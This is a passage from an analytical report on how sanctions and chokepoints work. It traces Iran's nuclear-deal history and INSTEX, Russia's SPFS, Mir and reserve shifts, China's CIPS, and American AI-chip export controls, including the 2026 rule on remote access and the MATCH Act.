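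Exclusion from the financial system explains Iran's first steps away from the nuclear deal better than its later ones, which were responses to violence as well as to lost trade. Iran dropped the limit on centrifuge numbers two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and to 60 per cent within days of sabotage at its main enrichment plant.

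From April 2021, President Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the administration replied that it had no legal way to give one. The talks stalled in 2022. In 2023, France, Germany and Britain declined to lift further sanctions on the date set in the deal because they held that Iran had been in breach since 2019, according to *JCPoA* (2023) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

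### Selling oil to China

Iran meanwhile sold crude to small independent refineries in China, which American pressure did little to deter. They bought it at a discount, often after ship-to-ship transfers had disguised its origin, and paid in renminbi through small banks with little American business to lose. Firms that track tankers estimate that Iran exported around 1.5 million barrels a day in 2024, about nine-tenths of it to China.

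This trade made it easier for Iran to refuse US demands, raising what Clayton and colleagues call the outside option. It was still a poor replacement for open markets. China bought nine-tenths of Iran's oil, so it could insist on a discount, and Iran could spend most of the renminbi it earned only in China. Iran had reduced its exposure to the US-controlled financial system, but had become dependent on China to do so.

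### INSTEX

On 31 January 2019, France, Germany and Britain announced a company called INSTEX, the Instrument for Supporting Trade Exchanges, as part of their effort to keep their side of the nuclear deal and preserve it (French Embassy in the UK, *France, UK and Germany issue joint statement on Iran*, 2019).

INSTEX worked by offsetting debts. A European importer that owed money to an Iranian supplier would instead pay a European exporter that was selling to Iran. INSTEX's Iranian counterpart, STFI, would arrange the matching payment inside Iran, so no bank would have to send money across the border.

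INSTEX completed its only transaction in March 2020. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* describes it as a sale of blood treatment medicine worth around €500,000. The EU and Iran traded about €21 billion in goods in 2017, so INSTEX's four years of business equalled about 13 minutes of trade at that rate.

INSTEX's ten shareholder governments closed it in March 2023, and each side blamed the other. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) reported strong demand from European exporters and said that Iran had blocked every further deal for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied, in a statement carried by the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune, that the Europeans had put no money or long-term credit into the channel and that Iran had never counted on it.

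European exporters may well have wanted to sell to Iran, but INSTEX, the European payment channel, relied on offsetting, which needs trade in both directions. Iran's main export to Europe was oil, and according to Bourse & Bazaar, European purchases of it ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its waivers. After that, INSTEX had little except credit to offset European sales. France proposed a $15 billion credit line that autumn, but it needed American consent and never took effect. INSTEX solved the problem of sending payments. The larger problem was that European refiners had stopped buying because they feared American penalties, and a new payment channel could not remove that fear.

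The episode is also a test of Farrell and Newman's expectation that allies were the most likely to build alternatives to American hubs. The allies had the motive, the legal power and an institution ready to use, but they handled only half a million euros in transactions.

### War, inspections and the treaty

The United States and Iran were negotiating again in the spring of 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war in which the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites.

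UN sanctions came back that September after France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the 2015 deal, used a clause that allowed any participant to restore them by complaining to the Security Council. No veto could stop this. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. About a month later Iran, which other states had shut out of a financial hub, used a physical chokepoint of its own by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf. A memorandum agreed in June was meant to halt the fighting, reopen the strait and allow 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. No agreement followed, and by October both governments were threatening to escalate,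 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). The Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States needed no deal because it had Iran's money and the strait.

Inspections have nearly stopped. Stephanie Liechtenstein reports in *Monitoring cannot proceed while under threat, Iran tells UN nuclear agency* (2026) that the IAEA has inspected only the Russian-built power station at Bushehr since the 2025 war and can't verify what became of the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers action there unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral.

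Iran remains a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though less securely than before. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for the government to consider leaving. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents the attacks on inspected sites as the reason. The foreign ministry says that Iran is still committed to the treaty. In *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried by the Dominican Republic Post, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group describes Iran as keeping one foot inside the treaty and the other near the exit. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, says in the same report that Iran fears inspectors' information would reach the United States and Israel and guide future strikes. If that fear is sincere, the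 panopticon effect has spread from banking to arms control, where agreements cannot work without information.

### The party that left

Iran kept to the deal's nuclear limits for more than three years, including about a year after the United States withdrew. It did so despite strong reasons to distrust the other side and sanctions relief that disappointed it from the start. During that time, the promise of access to a financial hub kept Iran in compliance.

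The United States, the hub state, left the deal. Relief from the most important American sanctions depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so one person could end it by declining to sign. The other participants could restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but if the United States cheated, Iran could only stop observing the limits itself. Clayton and colleagues show that a hub state can gain by promising restraint, but their result assumes that the promise holds. Because compliance had not secured financial access, Iran asked Biden for guarantees and, in 2026, insisted on conditions before talks. Mohsen Rezaei, who now helps direct Iran's diplomacy, wrote in October that there would be "no return to the status quo ante".

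Some defenders of the 2015 approach would argue that the exchange failed only because its relief was badly delivered, and that states controlling financial hubs can still bind themselves to such deals. The record of 2016 to 2018 partly supports them. Oil relief arrived quickly but banking relief hardly at all, and INSTEX later offered even less, so Iranians who had argued for the deal had little to show for it. Better banking access would have strengthened the deal's supporters in Tehran, but Iran was still complying when Washington decided to leave.

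Delivering the promised sanctions relief might have mattered in the United States too if more Americans had profited from the deal. The domestic sanctions that kept Iranian payments out of New York also kept most American companies out of Iran. The largest exception was Boeing's agreement to sell 80 aircraft to Iran Air for about $16.6 billion, but the Treasury revoked the licence after Trump withdrew from the deal. The United States lost very little by leaving, though a few more contracts of that size might not have changed his mind.

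## Russia: alternative payment systems, reserves and public opinion under sanctions

Western governments first talked of disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT in 2014 and did so in 2022. In those eight years, Russia built its own messaging service and card network and moved most of its reserves out of dollars. Iran, by contrast, had almost nothing to fall back on when its banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012.

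### The warning of 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States imposed sanctions on several businessmen and a bank close to Vladimir Putin. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing some Russian banks' cards almost at once. In August Britain urged the EU to consider cutting Russia off from SWIFT, and the European Parliament made a similar call in September. The EU did not cut Russia off, because Russian borrowers owed European banks a great deal of money and European utilities paid for Russian gas through SWIFT. Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, estimated that losing SWIFT could cut the country's output by 5 per cent in a year.

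The threat alone prompted Russia to start building its own payment systems. By the end of 2014 the central bank, the Bank of Russia, was running a first version of its own messaging service, known by its Russian initials as SPFS. That year it also set up a company to process card payments, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System*, and the company launched a domestic card brand, Mir, at the end of 2015. From 2015 the company processed every card payment inside Russia, including those made with Visa and Mastercard.

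The state could order people at home to use the new systems. It made banks pay public employees and pensioners through Mir cards, but Mir still had only 25.7 per cent of the card market in late 2021, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). By then, SPFS carried about a fifth of the financial messages that banks sent within Russia. Foreign banks had little reason to join SPFS while SWIFT still worked.

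The central bank changed its reserves faster. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal and its main shareholder, Oleg Deripaska. Between March and May, Russia's holdings of American government bonds fell from about $96 billion to $15 billion. The dollar's share of its reserves dropped from nearly half in 2017 to about a tenth at the start of 2022.

### The freeze of 2022

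Within days of Russia's full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the G7 and the EU banned dealings with the Russian central bank, freezing roughly $300 billion of its $640 billion in reserves. The EU also ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. The EU left Gazprombank connected because European buyers paid for gas through it.

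The Bank of Russia's own accounts for 1 January 2022 show what it had prepared for:

| Asset | Share of reserves |
|---|---|
| Euro | 33.9% |
| Gold | 21.5% |
| Yuan | 17.1% |
| US dollar | 10.9% |
| Pound, yen and other currencies | 16.6% |

These holdings would have protected Russia fairly well against the United States acting alone, but they protected it badly against the United States and its allies together, because the bank had put much of the money it moved out of dollars into euros. Only the yuan and the gold in its own vaults, together about 39 per cent, were clearly out of the allies' reach. The allies froze less than the remaining 61 per cent or so, which was in other currencies, probably because some of that money was held in places that did not take part. Clayton and colleagues estimate that an American coalition has about ten times as much power over Russia as the United States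 has alone.

Most of the frozen money is in the EU. For more than three years the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by a unanimous vote, which gave each member government a chance to end it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite.

### What the preparations softened

Mir was the clearest success. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked at home, because the state's company already processed the payments. Mir cards then gradually replaced them. By the start of 2025 Russians held 400.6 million Mir cards out of 515.8 million cards in total, and Mir accounted for two-thirds of card transactions, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025). By May 2026 Visa and Mastercard had less than 17 per cent of the market.

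Mir was much less useful outside Russia. Several Turkish banks accepted the cards in 2022 but stopped that September, after the US Treasury warned foreign banks about new agreements with Mir's operator. The Treasury sanctioned the operator itself in February 2024.

The preparations did not prevent a financial panic either. The ruble lost about a third of its value in two weeks. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent and limited withdrawals of foreign currency. Together with the government, it also made exporters sell four-fifths of their foreign earnings. The ruble had recovered by the end of April. Russia's output fell by 1 to 2 per cent in 2022, much less than the 8.5 per cent the International Monetary Fund had forecast that spring.

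Energy exports explain more of this resilience than SPFS or Mir. Europe kept buying Russian oil and gas at very high prices for much of 2022, and Russia's surplus with the rest of the world passed $200 billion that year. The allies could have blocked those payments but chose not to, because losing the supply would have hurt them too. Heavy military spending then drove growth for two years. Growth slowed from 4.9 per cent in 2024 to 1.0 per cent in 2025, according to the Bank of Russia's annual summary, *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026).

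The Mir card network worked because everyone who needed to adopt it was subject to Russian law. Payments abroad also need a willing foreign bank. Similarly, a state can control the compute it already owns, but getting chips from abroad requires a willing foreign supplier.

### SPFS since the invasion

SPFS carries messages in SWIFT's formats as well as its own, for about one ruble per message. It does not transfer money, and the Bank of Russia advises that it works efficiently only between banks that already hold accounts with each other. A foreign bank that closes its accounts with Russian banks therefore has no use for the service.

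The number of users has begun to shrink, as Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026) reported from central bank figures:

| Date | Organisations using SPFS | Change in message traffic over the year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 584 | +23% |
| End of 2025 | 579 | −11% |
| Middle of 2026 | 573 | – |

The 2024 growth figure comes from TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*, which also gives a total of 177 foreign users at the end of that year. SWIFT has about twenty times as many users as SPFS.

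In June 2024 the EU barred its banks outside Russia from using SPFS. That November the US Treasury warned that it might treat any foreign bank's decision to join as a red flag and act more aggressively against that bank. The number of users has fallen by only 11 since then, and outsiders can't easily tell who left, because the central bank took the list of users off its website in April 2022. The central bank attributes the drop in traffic to several large banks temporarily moving their messages to another of its systems in early 2025. If a few Russian banks can shift the total that much, most of the traffic is probably domestic. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reaches the same conclusion.

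### How CIPS differs from SWIFT

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) settles payments in yuan by moving money from one bank's balance to another's. The press often presents it as a rival to SWIFT, which carries payment instructions but does not settle payments. The nearest American equivalent to CIPS is CHIPS, a private system that settles large dollar payments.

If a company in Kazakhstan owes a Chinese supplier one million yuan, its bank in Almaty instructs a Chinese bank that is a direct participant in CIPS, meaning it has an account there. The Chinese bank enters the payment, and CIPS moves one million yuan from that bank's balance to the balance of the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. The Almaty bank, an indirect participant, often sends its instruction over SWIFT. If it lost access to SWIFT, CIPS could still move yuan, but the Almaty bank would need another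 way to instruct its Chinese partner.

CIPS can carry messages itself, mainly for direct participants. In 2022, analysts often estimated that about four-fifths of its payments depended on SWIFT messages. FXC Intelligence (2026), a company that collects data on cross-border payments, still describes the share as large. An American order cutting Chinese banks off from SWIFT would therefore also disrupt CIPS, at least until more of its users had installed other connections.

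CIPS is far larger than SPFS and is still growing. At the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 participants, 211 of them direct, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions had used it, according to Economic Daily's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026). Asia has 73 per cent of the indirect participants, and about a third of the total are in mainland China.

China's cross-border payment system, CIPS, handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24.6 trillion) in 2024, 43 per cent more than in 2023. The figure comes from *China Processes 175,000,000,000,000 Yuan Across 189 Countries* (2025), an article on the cryptocurrency site The Daily Hodl, which took it from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. More recent figures from FXC Intelligence suggest slower growth. Daily volume averaged a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, but 674 billion in May, only 5 per cent more than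 a year earlier. The war in the Gulf may explain part of the March peak, since Iran was reportedly demanding tolls in yuan from ships in the Strait of Hormuz. CHIPS, the US dollar clearing system, handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to Payments Dive, about 20 times the daily volume of CIPS in May 2026.

CIPS can be useful to China without overtaking the dollar system. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, compares it to an insurance policy, because it could expand quickly if the United States cut China off. Fishman, a former American sanctions official, traces China's payment systems to the 2014 sanctions on Russia, which showed Chinese leaders what might happen to them. That can only be part of the explanation, because China's central bank had announced its plans for CIPS in 2012. The sanctions probably gave CIPS a second purpose and more money.

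### Paying for Russian trade

Before the invasion, dollars and euros paid for more than four-fifths of Russia's exports and the yuan for less than 1 per cent. By the end of 2023 the yuan's share was about a third. Since then, the Bank of Russia's figures have grouped currencies by whether the issuing state is "friendly", the official Russian term for a state that has not imposed sanctions.

| Period | Rubles | "Friendly" currencies | Dollar, euro and other "unfriendly" currencies |
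|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 54% | about 31% | about 15% |
| February 2026 | 60% | about 27% | 13.1% |

The yuan makes up most of the group of "friendly" currencies, so its share of Russian trade was at most about 31 per cent in 2025 and 27 per cent in February 2026 (the February figure is based on TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February*). Its share has probably fallen since 2023 as the ruble's has grown. Between 90 and 99 per cent of trade between Russia and China settles in rubles and yuan, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The People's Bank of China's *RMB Internationalization Report (2025)* shows that China settled only 27.2 per cent of its overall goods trade in yuan in 2024.

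A yuan payment through a Chinese bank can bypass the American financial system, but the bank usually has other business that goes through it. The United States used this dependence in December 2023, when President Biden signed an order allowing the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments for fear of losing access to the American system, the same fear that had kept European refiners from buying Iranian oil. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 per cent in March 2024 from a year earlier, and by about 14 per cent in April.

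The threat made the trade more expensive but did not stop it. Russian importers turned to small regional banks and paid middlemen to route the money, and China's exports to Russia rose by about 4 per cent in 2024. In September 2024 yuan became so scarce in Moscow that banks were paying annual interest rates of more than 100 per cent to borrow them overnight. Moving from dollars to yuan had left Russian banks dependent on Chinese banks' willingness to lend. The Bank of Russia reported that cross-border payments became easier in 2025.

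Some of the traffic has moved to channels built to avoid large banks. One of them, A7, is partly owned by the Russian state bank Promsvyazbank and uses a digital token, A7A5, whose value follows the ruble. Promsvyazbank's chief executive said that about 15,000 companies used A7 and that it handled up to 2,000 payments a day, according to Sputnik's *揺らぐグローバル決済システム その陰で、代替システムは独自の市場へと変化* (2026). These numbers are best taken as an upper limit, because Sputnik is Russian state media and the bank has an interest in promoting A7. Even 2,000 payments a day is small beside the roughly 36,000 that CIPS settled on an average day in March.

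The United States has not always enforced its sanctions on Russia as strictly as it could. In April 2026, when the Gulf war was restricting oil supplies, the Treasury let Russian crude already at sea reach its buyers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that stopping it overnight would have driven up world prices. Enforcement would have hurt the hub state itself enough that it changed its policy. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that such exceptions lead buyers to expect leniency whenever the market is tight.

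### Gold and the dollar

Russia's move into gold raises the question of whether sanctioned states in general do the same. Two research projects have looked across countries.

In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell compared the number of presidential orders imposing American sanctions on each country with its central bank's reserves. Countries facing more orders tended to hold more of their reserves in gold. McDowell also examined how individual governments, including those of Russia, Turkey and Venezuela, adopted policies meant to reduce their use of the dollar. These governments had more success with reserves than with trade, because a central bank can change its holdings by itself, but an exporter who wants to be paid in another currency has to find a buyer who agrees.

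Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, in *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), identified 14 "active diversifiers", countries that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points over two decades. All were emerging economies. Sanctions by the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, which issue the main reserve currencies, were associated with a higher share of gold, and there was some evidence that the effect was larger when several of them acted jointly. A central bank sanctioned only by the United States can move into euros or yen, as Russia did after 2018, but gold is one of the few assets left if all the issuers impose sanctions.

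Neither project can show that sanctions cause the whole shift. A government planning something that will bring sanctions may buy gold first, and central banks also buy gold when they expect other assets to do badly. Poland, an American ally with no reason to expect sanctions, was the largest official buyer in 2024. Still, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, up from an average of about 470 tonnes a year in the 2010s, and the timing fits a reaction to the freeze.

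People who doubt that sanctions threaten American financial power point out that the dollar's position has hardly changed, and the main measures support them. The table uses data from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and Swift. Shares of currency trades add up to 200 per cent because each trade involves two currencies.

| Measure | Dollar, around the start of 2022 | Dollar, latest | Yuan, around the start of 2022 | Yuan, latest |
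|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange reserves | 59% | 57% | 3% | 2% |
| Currency trades | 88% | 89% | 7% | 8.5% |
| Payments over Swift | 40% | 51% | 3% | under 3% |

The dollar's share of reserves had been falling slowly since 1999, when it was 71 per cent. In 2024 Arslanalp and colleagues found no sign that the decline had sped up. They had earlier shown that only a quarter of the shift out of dollars went into yuan, and the rest into the currencies of smaller economies, such as Australia, Canada and South Korea, most of which joined the sanctions on Russia. At the end of 2021 Russia alone held nearly a third of the world's yuan reserves.

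Fishman offers a reason why the dollar even gained ground in payments. The G7 froze Russia's reserves together, so a government worried about a freeze would be no safer holding euros, pounds or yen than dollars, and the dollar is more convenient.

These figures miss some of the change. Swift's data exclude payments whose instructions travel by other routes, including some that go through CIPS, and the reserve figures exclude gold. More importantly, a world average doesn't reliably show the position of any one target. Russia's economy is too small to affect the dollar's global share very much, but the share of its own trade that it settles in "unfriendly" currencies has fallen from more than four-fifths to about 15 per cent. The United States still has power over the banks that serve Russia, but it has much less left to cut off in Russia itself. A government deciding whether it can risk defying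 a hub state looks at its own dependence, and Russia's has shrunk a great deal while the dollar has stayed dominant.

### Whether pressure rallies the public

Governments that impose sanctions often hope that the public in the target state will blame its own leaders. Critics expect people to rally behind those leaders against the foreign governments instead. Survey experiments can test both ideas by giving randomly chosen groups different information and then asking everyone the same questions. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the information.

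Timothy Frye, a political scientist, ran experiments in two surveys in Russia and published the results in 2019. Telling people about the sanctions did not rally them behind the government, and some groups withdrew their support. It did lower their opinion of the states that imposed the sanctions. People reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. The annexation was very popular in Russia, so any reminder of the dispute could benefit the government.

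Frye found that sanctions increased hostility to the hub state without increasing loyalty to the Russian government. For a treaty, the hostility may matter more over time, because it could help a later government justify the expense of substitutes.

*To Russia with Love?* (2023), by the economists Robert Gold, Julian Hinz and Michele Valsecchi, uses election results and reaches a somewhat different conclusion. It estimates how much trade each Russian district lost because of the 2014 sanctions and compares voting before and after. For the average district, exposure to sanctions raised the vote share of Putin and his party by about 13 per cent, mostly at the Communists' expense. Russian elections are neither free nor fair, which makes such numbers hard to interpret, although fraud could explain the pattern only if it had grown in step with lost trade. The survey and election results can both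 be right, since a reminder during a survey is a mild treatment compared with years of lost business, especially when state television explains those losses to the public.

Polls by the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, suggest that war, more than sanctions, rallies Russians behind Putin. His approval rose from 65 per cent in January 2014 to 80 per cent in March, when Russia took Crimea and months before the West imposed sanctions on whole sectors of the economy. It rose again from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent in March, but the invasion and the heaviest sanctions arrived together, so the polls cannot separate their effects. In 2018 it fell from 79 per cent in May to 67 per cent in July after the government announced a higher pension age. Western sanctions were still in force, but Russians could see that their own government was responsible for this loss.

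Survey answers given since the invasion need more caution, because criticising the war can lead to prison. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub measured the problem in 2022 with a list experiment. They asked one group how many statements on a list they agreed with, without asking which ones, and gave another group the same list with support for the war added. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who support the war without requiring anyone to reveal their own view. The estimate was 53 per cent, compared with 68 per cent among people asked directly. A majority still supported the war, but fear may explain about 15 points of the apparent rally.

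Israel is a useful comparison because people there can answer surveys freely. In a 2018 article, Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit studied the EU's 2015 decision to require labels on goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The economic cost was tiny, but Israelis became more hostile to Europe and more supportive of hardline policies. In a separate experiment, the researchers described imaginary sanctions that varied in severity and sender. People became more willing to make concessions only when the sanctions were comprehensive and came from a key strategic ally, which for Israelis means the United States. The researchers considered that combination very unlikely. Answers about imaginary sanctions also may not predict reactions to real ones.

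## American chip controls and China's own chip industry

When the United States cut Iran off from banking, it offered to restore access in return for limits on the nuclear programme. It has mostly made China no such offer over chips. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and the rules issued the next month had that aim. Because China generally had no terms to meet, the case is weak evidence of whether a cut-off makes a state comply, but it is the best evidence of how fast a large state can replace what it has lost.

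### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is the exception because it could comply and did. It had admitted selling American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and it halted its main operations within a month. President Trump then offered a settlement. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the Americans, and the ban ended in July. The ban forced ZTE to comply, but it also alarmed Beijing. Ten days after it began, Xi Jinping visited a chip plant in Wuhan and urged the country to master core technologies itself.

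Huawei was larger and better prepared. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The listing did not cover the phone chips that Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, because they were not American exports. In 2020 the department extended its controls to these chips with a foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American law to items made abroad with certain American software or machinery, which nearly every chip plant uses. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021.

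Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, map the industry as four networks (design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find the United States marginal in all of them except design. The country accounted for only 13 per cent of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, but its control of design let it block sales of finished chips between two other countries. This extends Farrell and Newman's theory to cases where a state disrupts one network by controlling a hub in another that feeds it.

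### The chip rules of 2022 and the chips that met them

In October 2022 the United States extended its chip controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole country. New rules required companies to get a licence, which officials would normally refuse, before selling China the most capable AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also barred American citizens from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, adopted their own controls in 2023.

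The rules define a capable chip partly by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the 2022 threshold of 4,800. Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed just within each new limit.

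| Date | Test for a chip | What Nvidia offered China next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, together with fast links to other chips | H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the links, or a lower TPP packed into a small area | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for fast memory or links too, which caught the H20 | RTX Pro 6000D, with slower memory |
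| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 |

The H800 had the full computing power of Nvidia's best chip of the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole that had allowed its sale to China with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A companion rule covered more types of chipmaking equipment and required licences to export it to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade-law summary *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines.

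The Trump administration then changed direction. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August took 15 per cent of the revenue in exchange for licences. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the government received 25 per cent.

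The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for China and Macau. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places. The rule also caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. China then restricted purchases, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

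### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014, well before anyone rented chips to train large AI models.

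The gap became a scandal in Washington through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a confrontation with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Lutnick's department, wrote the new rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

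The rule took effect on 19 November. It regulates renting through the hardware, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if three conditions hold:

1. The chip will go into a data centre that provides computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
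2. The power provided to such companies exceeds 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that operate as one.
3. The seller has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly probable.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, or 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200s at 40,000 TPP each. In a year of steady use, 760 H200s could perform roughly half the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Companies now train leading models on tens of thousands of newer chips, so the limit leaves Chinese customers room only for smaller projects. The rule still applies if an exporter builds the chips into a foreign-made server, and a data centre that takes on Chinese customers later may need a licence then. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The recommendation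 systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports on the shipments. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Stan adds that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or new licence rules. The five countries were mostly bystanders before, but they now have reason to see themselves as target states.

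The effect on China depends on how many licences the government grants. Rented compute was the part of China's supply that the United States could cut off fastest. Refusing licences would end both China's access to rented compute and its dependence on it.

### The MATCH Act

China could also make more of its own chips if it could keep buying and maintaining foreign machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have barred ASML from selling chipmaking machines to China or servicing them there, at a cost of up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Negotiators have softened the bill, which would now require ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to get American permission to service restricted machines in China and give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones.

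The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. Its supporters want to pass it inside the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's backing as the last approval the plan needed from lawmakers.

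Two other bills would accompany it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips.

The MATCH Act pressures allied governments by threatening their companies. The Dutch government called the act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Beijing had attacked the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML's exposure to China is already shrinking. China accounted for about 36 per cent of its sales in 2024, when Chinese plants were stocking up on machines, and ASML expects about 20 per cent this year.

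### How much China now makes

China's central government has financed chipmaking through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Local governments, state banks and tax relief add much more, but no estimate of the total is reliable.

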